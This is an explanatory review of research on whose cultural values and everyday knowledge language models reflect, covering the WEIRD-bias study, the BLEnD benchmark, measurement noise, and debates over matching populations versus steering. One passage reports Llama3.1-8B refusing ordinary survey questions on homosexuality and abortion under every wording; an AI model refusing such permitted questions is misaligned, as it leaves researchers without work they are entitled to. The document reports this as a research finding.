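# Whose culture do language models reflect? WEIRD bias and the dispute over cultural pluralism

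## The finding that language models answer like Western populations

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text that reads like a person's, and researchers routinely compare their performance with that of "humans". OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 claimed "human-level performance" on some professional and academic tests. The economist John Horton argued in 2023 that such models can stand in for people in simulated economic experiments, and some psychologists asked whether they could replace human participants in research. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked which people all such claims refer to. Psychology varies a great deal between societies, so a model that resembles "humans" must resemble some of them more than others.

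The five authors (Mohammad Atari, Mona Xue, Peter Park, Damián Blasi and Joseph Henrich) worked in Harvard's Department of Human Evolutionary Biology, and Henrich had already made a similar complaint about his own field. *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) objected that behavioural scientists made broad claims about human nature from samples of people in Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic (WEIRD) societies. The pun is deliberate, since these populations are unusual by world standards. On average they are more individualistic, more trusting of strangers and less deferential to authority than other people.

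A company first trains a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. People then rate the model's answers, and the company uses their feedback to make it more helpful and less offensive. Atari and his co-authors suspected that both the people who wrote the text and the people who rated the answers came disproportionately from WEIRD societies.

They dealt mainly with cultural values, meaning what people in a place approve of, believe or prefer. Cultural knowledge is separate and consists of facts about how people in a place live, such as what they eat on birthdays. A model could describe an Ethiopian wedding correctly in every detail and still answer questions about marriage as a Dutch respondent would.

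### GPT as one more country in the survey

The human answers in the comparison came from the World Values Survey (WVS), which interviews representative samples of adults, mostly face to face at home, about topics such as trust, religion, family, politics and migration. The survey has run for over forty years, with a redesigned questionnaire for each wave. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022), an earlier study of values in GPT-3, had already used the WVS as a reference. Atari and colleagues used the seventh wave, conducted between mid-2017 and early 2022. After cleaning the data, they had answers from 94,278 people in 65 nations.

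They then put the survey's questions to GPT and sampled 1,000 answers to each, to give the model a sample about the size of a country's. After further cleaning, 262 variables remained. In their results, they call the model simply "GPT". The paper appeared as a preprint in September 2023, and Henrich's publications page still lists it only as a preprint.

The first analysis grouped the 65 nations and GPT by the similarity of their answers, with every variable on a common scale. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, then to a cluster of Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away. In a similar analysis of six separate sets of questions, GPT was especially close to WEIRD populations on political attitudes.

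In the main test, the researchers correlated each nation's average human answers with GPT's answers across all the variables to measure how well GPT reproduced that nation's pattern of responses. They then correlated these results with each country's cultural distance from the United States, a measure of how much its survey answers differ from American ones. Muthukrishna and colleagues had published these distances in 2020, and they were available for 49 of the nations. The correlation was -.70, so GPT's answers tended to resemble a country's less the farther it was culturally from the United States. Cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation between countries in their resemblance to GPT (.70 squared is .49).

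Three checks supported the result. The rank-order correlation across countries was -.72. The relationship also held in a model that did not treat countries in the same region as independent cases. GPT's resemblance to a country also correlated with the country's score on the UN's Human Development Index (.85), its income per person (.85) and the share of its people online (.69).

The comparison with income and internet use deserves more attention than the headline correlation with cultural distance. Cultural distance is calculated from survey answers, and GPT's answers are close to those of the United States, so its resemblance to other populations should fall somewhat as their cultural distance from the United States grows. Income and internet use are measured outside the survey, yet they track GPT's resemblance to a population about as closely as cultural distance does, or more so. This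 suggests that "rich and connected" describes the populations GPT resembles at least as well as "culturally close to America" does.

The main correlation also uses only national averages, which hide disagreement within a country. A graduate in Addis Ababa may answer much as GPT does even though the Ethiopian average is far from GPT's answers, and a devout farmer in Alabama may find the model's answers foreign. Averages also don't show how widely answers vary. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that models' responses were much more concentrated than those of human respondents. A model could therefore match the average American and still leave out most of the range of American opinion.

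### Nearest to WEIRD populations, yet unlike any population

GPT's closest neighbours are WEIRD populations, but GPT is not a typical member of the group. Atari and colleagues also ran a principal components analysis, which condenses many questions into a few underlying dimensions. The results matched the earlier finding on the first two dimensions, which accounted for 34.3% of the variation, but GPT was an outlier among the human populations on the third and fourth.

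If GPT simply answered like an American, researchers could use it in place of American respondents but not others. If it instead differs from every population and is only closest to Americans, it is a doubtful substitute for anyone. Some researchers go further and argue that models' response patterns align with no human group. The survey results fall between these positions, since GPT's answers differ from those of every population but least from those of WEIRD ones.

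One of two further tests that went beyond attitudes was the triad task, in which a person sees three items and picks the two that are most closely related. Given shampoo, hair and beard, a person might pair hair with beard because both are kinds of hair, or hair with shampoo because they are used together. Psychologists call the first style, sorting by abstract category, analytic and the second holistic. WEIRD people choose the analytic pairing more often. The researchers gave GPT the same 20 triads 1,100 times and compared its answers with those of 31 human populations. Its answers were closest to those from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. However, nearly all the human data came from people who took the test on a website, which is a weaker basis for describing a nation than the WVS's household samples.

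In the other test, psychologists ask people to complete the sentence "I am..." ten or twenty times. WEIRD respondents tend to list personal attributes ("I am hard-working"), while people in many other societies more often mention roles and family ties. The researchers asked GPT to list ten ways "an average person" might complete the sentence, rather than to complete it about itself. They again did this 1,100 times, and GPT mostly produced personal attributes. Its answers therefore described a WEIRD person, although most people in the world are not WEIRD.

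### The authors' explanation and their doubts about easy fixes

Atari and colleagues call their explanation "WEIRD in, WEIRD out", after the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out". People outside WEIRD societies are less likely to be literate, to use the internet, or to leave text where AI companies can easily collect it. They cite a UN estimate that about 3.6 billion people had no internet access in 2023. English is also heavily over-represented in the available text. Human feedback may skew the models further, because the people who judge whether an answer is harmful or offensive apply norms that differ between societies. The researchers inferred this explanation from the pattern of results and did not test whether varying the training data changed the answers, so they qualify the claim with "most likely".

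They propose more diverse training text and more diverse annotators to rate the answers. They doubt that larger models will solve the problem, since a larger model trained on the same internet takes in more of the same skew. They are also wary of corrections after training, because "diversity" means different things in different places. It may suggest race and ethnicity in one country and the gap between town and countryside in a more homogeneous one.

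Atari has kept to this view. In an interview for MacAndrew's *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (2026), he said that follow-up experiments with newer models and with the survey questions in Spanish produced largely the same results. Spanish is a fairly weak test, because Uruguay's answers were already among the closest to GPT's. He advised people who work with AI to be "allergic to the term human" and to name the population they mean.

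Atari and colleagues have also studied how well models estimate other people's values, rather than the answers models give as their own. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates of moral norms in 48 nations with survey data from 90,802 people. The models overstated moral concern in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia and understated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia, according to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026). The underestimates persisted when the researchers prompted the models in local languages, including Arabic and Urdu. Atari told Dolan that the likely causes are biases in the data and the way developers make models "appropriate as chatbots".

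### Newer models and models from other countries

The 2023 result came from one American model and might have been specific to it. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested ten American and ten Chinese models on a questionnaire about moral foundations and on 19 WVS questions, which ask whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and corporal punishment can be justified. Compared with the answers of thousands of Chinese and American respondents, all the models' answers were closer to the Americans'. On the WVS questions, this lean was only about a tenth smaller in the Chinese models than in the American ones, and asking in Chinese or telling a model that it was Chinese did little to reduce it. A few topics, including homosexuality, casual sex and corporal punishment, produced most of the gap on the WVS. Because the comparison covered only two countries,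 the study cannot show whether the models' answers are even closer to those of another country, such as Sweden.

Models also lean Western when they give advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports an audit in which Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini responded to ten personal dilemmas across ten countries. The researchers scored 840 responses against each country's WVS data. The responses were more individualist than the survey data by an average of 0.76 on the audit's scale, by 0.82 for India and by 1.85 for Nigeria. Japan was the exception. Responses for Japan were more collectivist than the survey data by 0.43, which the researchers attribute to stereotypes of traditional Japan. A model that has been told a user's country can therefore also err in the collectivist direction.

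### How exactly anyone can place a model

Many studies present their results on the cultural map that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel devised. The map places countries on two axes. One runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, trust and political participation. The other runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and national pride, to secular ones. A country's position depends on ten survey measures, including happiness, trust in other people, the importance of God, and whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable. A principal components analysis reduces the country's average answers to two coordinates.

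Researchers can place a model on the map in the same way. The models in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* landed in the Catholic European zone when asked to answer as a "typical person". *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points out that the United States lies nearer to the survival end than Australia or the Nordic countries do, so "Western" and "American" are not interchangeable here.

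Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked how trustworthy such coordinates are. Building on a 2024 study of GPT models by Tao and colleagues, they put the ten questions to 12 models and drew the map from survey data for 88 countries. They used 30 versions of the instructions, combining three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a typical person". They also repeated one version ten times with different random seeds, the starting numbers that control the randomness in a model's output.

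For each model and question they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across wordings) ÷ spread between models

Each spread is a standard deviation. In an invented example, three models are asked on a ten-point scale whether divorce is justifiable, and their average answers are 8.0, 8.5 and 9.0, so the spread between models is 0.5. The first model's answers have a spread of 0.2 across seeds and 0.4 across wordings. These add up to 0.6, so its ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2. A ratio above 1 means that noise outweighs signal, and a single run of the survey cannot reliably distinguish this model from the others.

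Nguyen and Ahmad could compute a ratio for 117 model-question pairs. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of them (42%), and the highest was 5.56. Their results by model follow, with positions under the neutral tone.

| Model | Developer's base | Survival to self-expression | Traditional to secular | Median noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 | 1.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | -1.72 | 0.00 |
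| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Gemma2-2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 | 1.10 |
| Phi3-Mini | United States | 3.00 | -1.16 | 0.99 |
| Llama3.1-8B | United States | no position | no position | 1.34 |
| Mistral-7B | Europe | 3.66 | -1.51 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 | 1.54 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | -0.60 | 0.25 |
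| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 | 1.65 |
| AceGPT-7B | Saudi Arabia and China | no position | no position | 0.93 |

All ten models with a position on the map fall in its self-expression half, where the first coordinate is above zero. That half is broad enough to include both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-3B, which are about seven units apart. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, a shift comparable to the distance between countries, though it moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.11. A claim that a model "is closest to Denmark" may therefore depend as much on how the instructions are phrased as on the model.

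A high ratio does not show that the Western lean is noise. The "signal" in the ratio is the spread between models, so the ratio can be high simply because the models give much the same answer. In the invented example, a country that averages 3 on divorce is at least five points from every model, and noise of 0.6 is too small to explain that gap. On the real question about homosexuality, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Phi3-Mini all gave the maximum answer of 10, "always justifiable", every time. The choice of tone does not explain the lean either, since the friendly and combative versions on average pushed models further toward self-expression and secular values.

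Llama3.1-8B refused to answer questions about homosexuality or abortion under any wording, and AceGPT-7B refused to answer about national pride, so neither has a position. These questions are among those that best separate cultures, and they are also the ones developers are most likely to train models to avoid. Surveys of this kind may get harder to run as that training spreads.

Nguyen and Ahmad use the Chinese and Arabic-oriented models to challenge the "WEIRD in, WEIRD out" account. They reason that if training text determined a model's values, Qwen should lean toward China and AceGPT toward the Arab world. All three Qwen models instead fall well inside the self-expression half. AceGPT, which was further trained on Arabic text, has no valid position. Filling in its missing answer with a neutral value placed it near East Asia and Eastern Europe, but the researchers offer this only as an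 illustration and do not endorse it. They conclude that the models' lean reflects this survey as researchers have so far given it, in English and with ten questions, more than it reflects training data.

That claim goes further than the evidence allows. A model with no valid position cannot count for or against the theory. Nine of the twelve models are small, with 8 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) or fewer, and all of them answered in English. The lean that Haslett and colleagues found persisted when the questions were in Chinese, so English prompts alone cannot explain it. Chinese developers also do not necessarily train their models on Chinese data. Haslett and colleagues note that about half the text on the web is in English, and that OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training on the output of GPT models. Because developers keep their training data secret,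 the cause of the lean is unsettled even where the lean itself is well established.

Researchers also disagree about the remedy. Some want a model's answers to match the spread of opinion in the population it serves, some want it to adapt to a specific culture when asked, and some want communities to build and govern their own models.

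## What models know about daily life in different places

Researchers test models' cultural knowledge separately from their values, using questions that local people have already answered. A survey of values cannot measure this knowledge, because a model can answer questions about divorce as Swedes do without knowing what Swedish schools serve for lunch. A model can also know a custom without sharing the values behind it.

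Much knowledge about daily life rarely appears in writing. Encyclopedias describe national holidays, but few people write down what preschool children snack on. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) created *BLEnD* (Benchmark for LLMs on Everyday Knowledge in Diverse Cultures and Languages) to test such knowledge. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions and answers on which researchers can compare models.

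### How BLEnD works

BLEnD covers 16 countries and regions, including West Java, Assam and Northern Nigeria. At least two people from each place wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six areas of life: food, sport, family, education, holidays and leisure, and work. The researchers removed duplicates and questions that made sense in only one country, which left 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" They then put each country's name into the templates and translated them. The final questions are in 13 languages.

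Five local annotators usually answered each question, each giving up to three short answers. All were native speakers, and all except those answering for North Korea had spent more than half their lives in the place they answered for. The resulting dataset has about 52,600 question-answer pairs, of which 15,000 are short-answer and the rest multiple choice.

One template asks what street food people like to eat. Four Ethiopian annotators said chips and two said qollo, a roasted-grain snack. In the short-answer format, a model gets the question in Amharic or English and replies freely. The reply is correct if it contains any answer that any Ethiopian annotator gave, so "chips" and "qollo" earn the same credit. Software first reduces words to their base forms, so that "taco" matches "tacos". The score for a country is then:

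score = (questions with a matching reply ÷ questions asked) × 100

Myung and colleagues averaged this over two sets of instructions, one asking only for the answer and one telling the model to answer as a person from the country.

The multiple-choice format exists only in English. The most popular local answer becomes the correct option, and the wrong options come mainly from other countries' answers to the same question. For Ethiopia, the correct option could be chips, and the wrong ones doner kebab (Azerbaijan), tacos (Mexico) and tofu rice (North Korea). A wrong option needs at least two votes in the country it comes from and must not resemble any answer from the country the question is about. Tacos could not be a wrong option for the United States, because one American annotator named them.

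A model can often answer a multiple-choice question about daily life by elimination. One example in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) is a question about which sport men in Ireland most like to watch, with baseball, basketball, cricket and football as the options. A model can choose football with very little knowledge of Ireland, and without working out whether the annotators meant soccer or Gaelic football.

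### The results in 2024

Myung and colleagues tested 16 models. On short-answer questions, the models averaged 79.22% on the United States in English and 12.18% on Ethiopia in Amharic. GPT-4, the best model overall, scored 83.19% and 25.85% on the same two sets.

The scoring could explain part of that gap, but it cannot be the main cause. Questions about the United States have an average of 4.38 accepted answers, compared with 2.55 for Ethiopia, so there are more ways to get an American question right. But GPT-4 scored 80.95% on questions about South Korea, which average only 2.83 accepted answers, and 49.06% on questions about Assam, which have the highest average.

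Scores also differed between countries that share a language. GPT-4 did 31.63 points worse on questions about North Korea than on questions about South Korea, although both sets were in Korean. People who examined a sample of its wrong answers about North Korea found that most reflected a South Korean point of view and 18% used words that only South Koreans use. GPT-4 also named a non-existent basketball player as Azerbaijan's most famous, and it often answered questions about food in West Java with a cliché, seblak, which is one of the region's best-known dishes.

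Models generally did better in the local language when it had plenty of digital text, and better in English when it did not. GPT-4 scored 79.0% in Spanish and 67.9% in English on questions about Spain, but 25.9% in Amharic and 46.0% in English on questions about Ethiopia. It evidently had information about Ethiopia that it could not use in Amharic. Hausa was an exception for the strongest models. On questions about Northern Nigeria, GPT-4 scored 45.9% in Hausa and 37.7% in English.

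Models built in Asia did well on questions about their home countries. On China, in Chinese, the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 scored 78.3%, against 77.3% for GPT-4. HyperCLOVA X, from the South Korean company Naver, scored 79.1% on South Korea, slightly below GPT-4. On North Korea it beat GPT-4 by 52.0% to 49.3%, but Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached 55.4%. These scores alone are only modest evidence in favor of local models, because the leads are small and HyperCLOVA X was much weaker elsewhere, scoring 30.0% on Algeria in Arabic against GPT-4's 67.6%.

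Haslett and colleagues found that Chinese models answered value questions more like Americans than like Chinese respondents. Together with the Qwen result, this suggests that a developer can give a model good knowledge of a country without giving it that country's values. The comparison is indirect, because Haslett and colleagues tested different models from the ones in BLEnD.

### The state of the evidence in 2026

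*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended BLEnD to 33 language-culture pairs, with additions including Basque, Irish, Tagalog, Moroccan Arabic and Sri Lankan Tamil. SemEval is a series of competitions in which research teams run their systems on the same test. Sixty-two teams made final submissions to this task, and the rules forbade them to train on the questions.

On the original questions, a few systems came close to perfect scores. One scored 100% on China and 97.8% on Ethiopia in Amharic, where GPT-4.1 with a simple instruction scored 35.4%. The organisers think it plausible that newer models' training data included BLEnD, which has been public since 2024. The same system also scored 97.8% on Ethiopia in English, and its scores in English and the local language were identical or nearly so for every country. This looks more like recall of published answers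 than knowledge of daily life.

The new questions are therefore better evidence. On multiple-choice questions, the top-ranked system averaged 94.8% and GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7%. On short-answer questions, GPT-4.1 matched the best average, 59.5%. The 35-point gap between the best averages suggests that models are far more reliable at recognising a local custom among foreign ones than at naming it unaided.

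The techniques the teams added did not improve the best short-answer average, but they helped in some smaller languages. The winning system, which retrieved relevant text before answering, scored 56.4% on questions about the Basque Country in Basque, against GPT-4.1's 46.0%. Another system had several models debate each answer and scored 54.8% on questions about Ireland in Irish, against 41.0%. One team found that retrieval improved results for Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes lowered them for Britain and the United States.

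GPT-4.1's short-answer scores on the new questions show the effect of language.

| Place | Local language | Score in local language (%) | Score in English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | Arabic | 31.2 | 43.4 |
| Sri Lanka | Tamil | 38.6 | 47.4 |
| Ireland | Irish | 41.0 | 60.0 |
| Basque Country | Basque | 46.0 | 53.6 |
| Egypt | Arabic | 64.6 | 58.2 |
| Japan | Japanese | 66.4 | 54.0 |
| France | French | 78.6 | 67.4 |

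Using Arabic improved models' results for Egypt but worsened them for Morocco, perhaps because Moroccans' everyday Arabic differs a good deal from the standard written language. The total amount of text in a language is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do for each country that uses it.

In English, GPT-4.1 scored 59.0% on questions about daily life in Sweden, 58.2% on Egypt and 61.2% on the Philippines. A model's values can therefore lean Western, as Atari and colleagues found for GPT, without the model scoring much higher on Sweden than on Egypt or the Philippines.

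GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and far stronger models have since replaced it. The competition's results do not cover the models of late 2026, but *PUMA* (2026), a Polish benchmark that uses images and documents, gives some idea of the progress. On questions about images of contemporary Polish life, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 36 and the newer Claude Fable 5 scored 62. Everyday life was still Fable 5's weakest subject of the three, behind Polish history and culture (76) and geography and the environment (85), as one would expect if people write less about it. Because the questions concern only Poland, they cannot show whether the gap between well-documented and poorly documented countries has narrowed.

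### Objections to the tests

BLEnD's annotators often disagreed. On average, the most popular answer to a question drew 3.16 votes out of five, or 63%. On street food, kebabs, burgers, and fish and chips tied in Britain with two votes each, while churros led in Spain with two. The short-answer format accepts every answer the annotators gave, but a multiple-choice question treats one answer as correct for the whole country.

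Five people are also a small sample of a country. The same five people answered for all of Ethiopia, and all were men under 40, four of them with a master's degree. Some question templates also suited some places poorly. When the researchers asked about popular weekend activities for a family with a child, three annotators in Northern Nigeria said sweeping. Three of the Ethiopians did not know what the most popular indoor sport was.

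The software that marks the answers also makes mistakes. One team in the 2026 competition asked people to re-mark its system's Persian answers, and they rated it 18 percentage points higher than the software had. Persian words take many forms, and the software missed correct answers that differed in form from the annotators'. An answer's length can also affect its mark. When Al Ghussin and colleagues gave a model a plain instruction and asked about amusement-park snacks in Azerbaijan, it named a pastry in a word or two. When told to answer for someone living there, it wrote a full sentence about pakhlava, which the software was more likely to mark wrong. Ousidhoum and colleagues kept exact matching because looser marking has its own errors. For example, "croissant" is close in meaning to "cake" or "bread", but it may be the wrong answer to a question about breakfast. An error of 18 points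 is larger than most of the language gaps in the table, so faulty marking may account for part of the low scores in Irish or Moroccan Arabic.

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticises BLEnD for naming the culture in the question, calling this a "linguistic crutch". A researcher could instead ask what people eat from street stalls, without naming a country, and see which country the model assumed. That would measure the model's default rather than its knowledge, but the default matters in practice because a user in Addis Ababa may not think to mention Ethiopia.

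In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) object to treating culture as a list of facts. They draw on sociolinguistics, where many researchers see culture as something people continually make by interacting with one another. In one of their examples, a Latina student in an American high school asks a girl from a rival gang, in Spanish, what she is looking at. The girl tells her not to speak Spanish because she doesn't speak it well enough. The two are arguing over who counts as properly Mexican, which no set of facts about Mexican-Americans would settle.

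Zhou and colleagues also reviewed the limitations acknowledged in 57 papers on culture and language technology. In 40% of the papers, the researchers acknowledged covering few cultures, and 36% of the papers used nationality as a stand-in for culture. Zhou and colleagues also argue that datasets drawn from online talk about cultures mostly record stereotypes, since people comment on what strikes them as distinctive. This argument applies less to BLEnD, whose annotators described their own countries and were told to avoid stereotyped questions. Zhou and colleagues recommend "localization", which means adapting a particular product to a particular audience. For a health chatbot, differences in medical literacy may matter more than nationality.

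Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, want members of a culture to judge how AI represents it. The term "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thick description of a wink explains what the wink meant, in addition to recording that an eye closed. The researchers, who work at Google, studied AI-generated images rather than text. They asked 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka to propose scenes from their own cultures, such as Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. The participants assessed the resulting images alone and then discussed them in four-hour workshops.

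Participants considered five things: whether an image was factually accurate, what was missing (Sri Lankan scenes without beaches), whether details fitted their own region or community, whether the parts of a scene belonged together, and what the image implied. One Pakistani participant said that women at the Press Club, where they go to protest, looked dressed for a picnic. Another objected that every man had a beard, which suggested a Western stereotype. Participants also disagreed about whether images should flatter their country or show its stray cats and electricity poles.

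BLEnD's scoring would miss much of this. Seblak may be a correct answer to one question about West Java, and only someone who reads many answers together will notice the caricature. But workshops are slow, and discussions among 37 people do not produce a score that researchers can compare across dozens of countries or recalculate for each new model. Qadri and colleagues see a place for thin tests and want both kinds.

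Ousidhoum and colleagues concede that defining culture by national borders is narrower than how anthropologists define it. They defend the borders and fixed topics as practical limits that make it feasible to collect answers in many places, and they invite others to add regions and annotators. This defence works best for comparisons within one country. For example, the same Moroccan annotators supplied the accepted answers for both of GPT-4.1's scores on Morocco, so disagreement among Moroccans cannot easily explain why the model scored 12 points higher in English. The defence is weaker for a claim that a model "knows Moroccan culture", because that claim would rest on a handful of people's answers to questions first written for other countries.

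## Matching a population or adapting to a named culture

A developer who wants to correct a model's Western lean can change the answers it gives by default, or can leave the default alone and make the model better at switching when a user names a culture. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, gave both aims exact definitions. Distributional matching means that, for any question, the model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is. If 30% of Kenyans would pick an answer, the model should pick it 30% of the time. Steerability means that when someone asks for a particular perspective, such as that of a culture or a school of political thought, the model's answer faithfully reflects it. (They also define Overton pluralism, in which one response sets out the whole range of reasonable answers.)

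### The case for matching

Most people who ask a chatbot a question do not say where they come from or request a particular point of view. They get the default answer, so any cultural bias in it affects all of them. Steering the model helps only those who know about the bias and think to correct it.

Matching also takes account of disagreement. Sorensen and colleagues object that the usual training on human feedback fits a model to the average preference and treats the variation around it as noise. Suppose that 40% of a population choose answer A, 30% B, 20% C and 10% D. A model that researchers question many times chooses A 95% of the time and B 5%. Its favourite answer is also the population's favourite, so a comparison of favourites would find a perfect match. To compare the whole spread, one takes the difference for each answer, ignores the sign, adds the differences up and halves the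 sum:

(|40 − 95| + |30 − 5| + |20 − 0| + |10 − 0|) ÷ 2 = 55%, or 0.55

Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the model's answers that would have to change to match the population's.

Averages can mislead even more. If half the people in a country answer 1 and half answer 10 on a ten-point scale for whether divorce is justifiable, the mean is 5.5. A model that answers 5 half the time and 6 the other half has the same mean, but it never gives an answer that anyone in the country gave, so the total variation distance is 1. For ordered scales like this one, researchers often prefer the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far along the scale the answers would have to move to match. Here every answer would have to move four places out of a possible nine, so the distance is 4 ÷ 9, or 0.44.

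Matching is an odd goal for a single conversation, however, because a person who asks a matched model a question once gets one answer, as if from a random member of the population. Sorensen and colleagues recommend matching mainly for work such as simulating a population or piloting a survey, and they acknowledge that randomness is unwelcome where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

### An attempt to train models on survey answers

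Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tried to move models closer to particular groups by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a small set of examples). They started with Google's Gemma3-12B, the Polish model Bielik-11B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, and asked each how important God is in a person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. They asked the question 100 times for each of 63 personas (short descriptions of a respondent by country, sex, age and education) and compared the answers with those of matching WVS respondents in the United States, China and Slovakia. They used Slovakia in place of Poland, which the latest wave of the survey did not cover.

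The models missed most of the variety in people's answers. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% of the real respondents answered 10, while Bielik answered 5 about 90% of the time. Qwen was furthest from the Chinese respondents, at a Wasserstein distance of 0.436. It mostly answered 7 or 8 for them, although 52% of them had answered 1.

Czolgowski and Iyasele then fine-tuned Bielik and Qwen on the five personas that each had represented worst. The training examples, about 1,000 for Qwen and 1,180 for Bielik, came from non-religious survey questions, so the models could not improve on the question about God by memorising its answers. Bielik's five targets were all American, and its answers for them moved 16.8% closer to the real ones. But the training had pushed its answers up the scale for nearly everyone. This brought its answers for Slovaks 10.4% closer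 but moved those for the largely secular Chinese 50.2% further away on average, and its five worst personas were now all older Chinese people. Qwen's five targets were all Chinese, and its answers for them moved 13.9% further away.

The 50.2% figure makes the damage to Bielik look larger than it was in absolute terms. Its average distance from Chinese respondents rose from 0.173 to about 0.25, still below its original distance of 0.288 from Americans. The study is also a weak test of matching because it covers only one question and three countries, and because the researchers trained the models on each group's most common answer, which cannot teach a model how answers are distributed within the group. It does show that correcting a model for one population can worsen its match with another, so a developer has to decide whose answers matter most.

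### Which population, and what it believes

Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population of a general model like ChatGPT would be, but leave the question open. A model that matched all the world's adults would give Indian and Chinese opinion together more than a third of the weight and New Zealand's almost none. A model that matched its own users would again favour rich and connected people. Matching each user's country would avoid both results, but the developer would have to know or guess the country, and the people in it would still disagree. In the worked example, the existing model never gives answer D, which 10% of people choose. A matched model would give it one time in ten, so those people would still get someone else's answer nine times in ten.

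The main objection to matching is that some widespread beliefs are harmful. The WVS asks whether it can be justifiable for a man to beat his wife. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) reports that 91% of respondents in New Zealand chose "never", compared with 23% in Tajikistan. A model that matched Tajik opinion would give an answer other than "never" about three times in four.

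Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia looked for this conflict in five existing models. They asked the models WVS questions and measured how closely the answers matched those of WEIRD countries. Three language models then judged whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, with the majority verdict deciding. BLOOM and Qwen, the least WEIRD of the five, gave more culturally varied answers but were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights, according to the study's summary.

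That figure compares BLOOM and Qwen with GPT-4 alone, in percentage points. The full results are less clear-cut. They give the percentage of each model's answers that the judges counted as violations under the Universal Declaration and three regional documents.

| Model | Universal Declaration | ASEAN declaration (Asia) | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
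| GPT-3.5 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| Qwen | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| BLOOM | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

GPT-3.5, which the study describes as the most WEIRD model, did about as badly as Qwen when judged against the Universal Declaration. Both GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. The judging was rough. When GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" kept from running in elections, the judges counted this as a violation of political rights, though the answer describes how elections work without endorsing it. The researchers checked 150 verdicts by hand and found 91% of them correct. But only about one answer in seven was a violation, so a judge that never found any would have been right about 86% of the time.

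A defender of matching can reply that human rights are not exclusively Western, since states in Asia, the Arab world and Africa have written their own charters. These could limit what a matched model says in each region. Sorensen and colleagues similarly propose matching only within a window of reasonable answers. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia used the regional charters only as further checklists for the same judges, but the results varied with the checklist. BLOOM had the most violations under the Universal Declaration, but fewer than GPT-3.5 under all three regional documents. The evidence that less WEIRD models are worse for human rights is therefore weak. The Tajik example does not depend on that evidence, though, and anyone who wants to match opinion in Tajikistan has to say where the matching stops.

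### The case for steering

Steering avoids having to choose a single population. Each user can choose a culture, so the same model can answer as a Jordanian for one user and as a Finn for the next. Tao, Viberg and colleagues point out in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023, published 2024) that steering costs almost nothing, whereas few people can afford to retrain a model. Steering also suits people who have to write in English at work but do not want to sound American.

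Their method, cultural prompting, tells the model that it is an average human being born and living in a given country. They tried it on five GPT models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, for 107 countries and territories. They asked the ten questions behind the cultural map, usually in ten wordings, and measured how far each model's position on the map was from the country's real one. With the three later models, cultural prompting reduced this distance for 71–81% of the countries and territories. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57. GPT-3 also improved for 80.4%, but its average fell only from 2.39 to 2.11, so the newer models made larger corrections, but not for more countries.

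Naming the country reduced GPT-4o's distance from Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36 but increased its distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43. Its default answers were already so close to Finland's that almost any change would have increased the distance.

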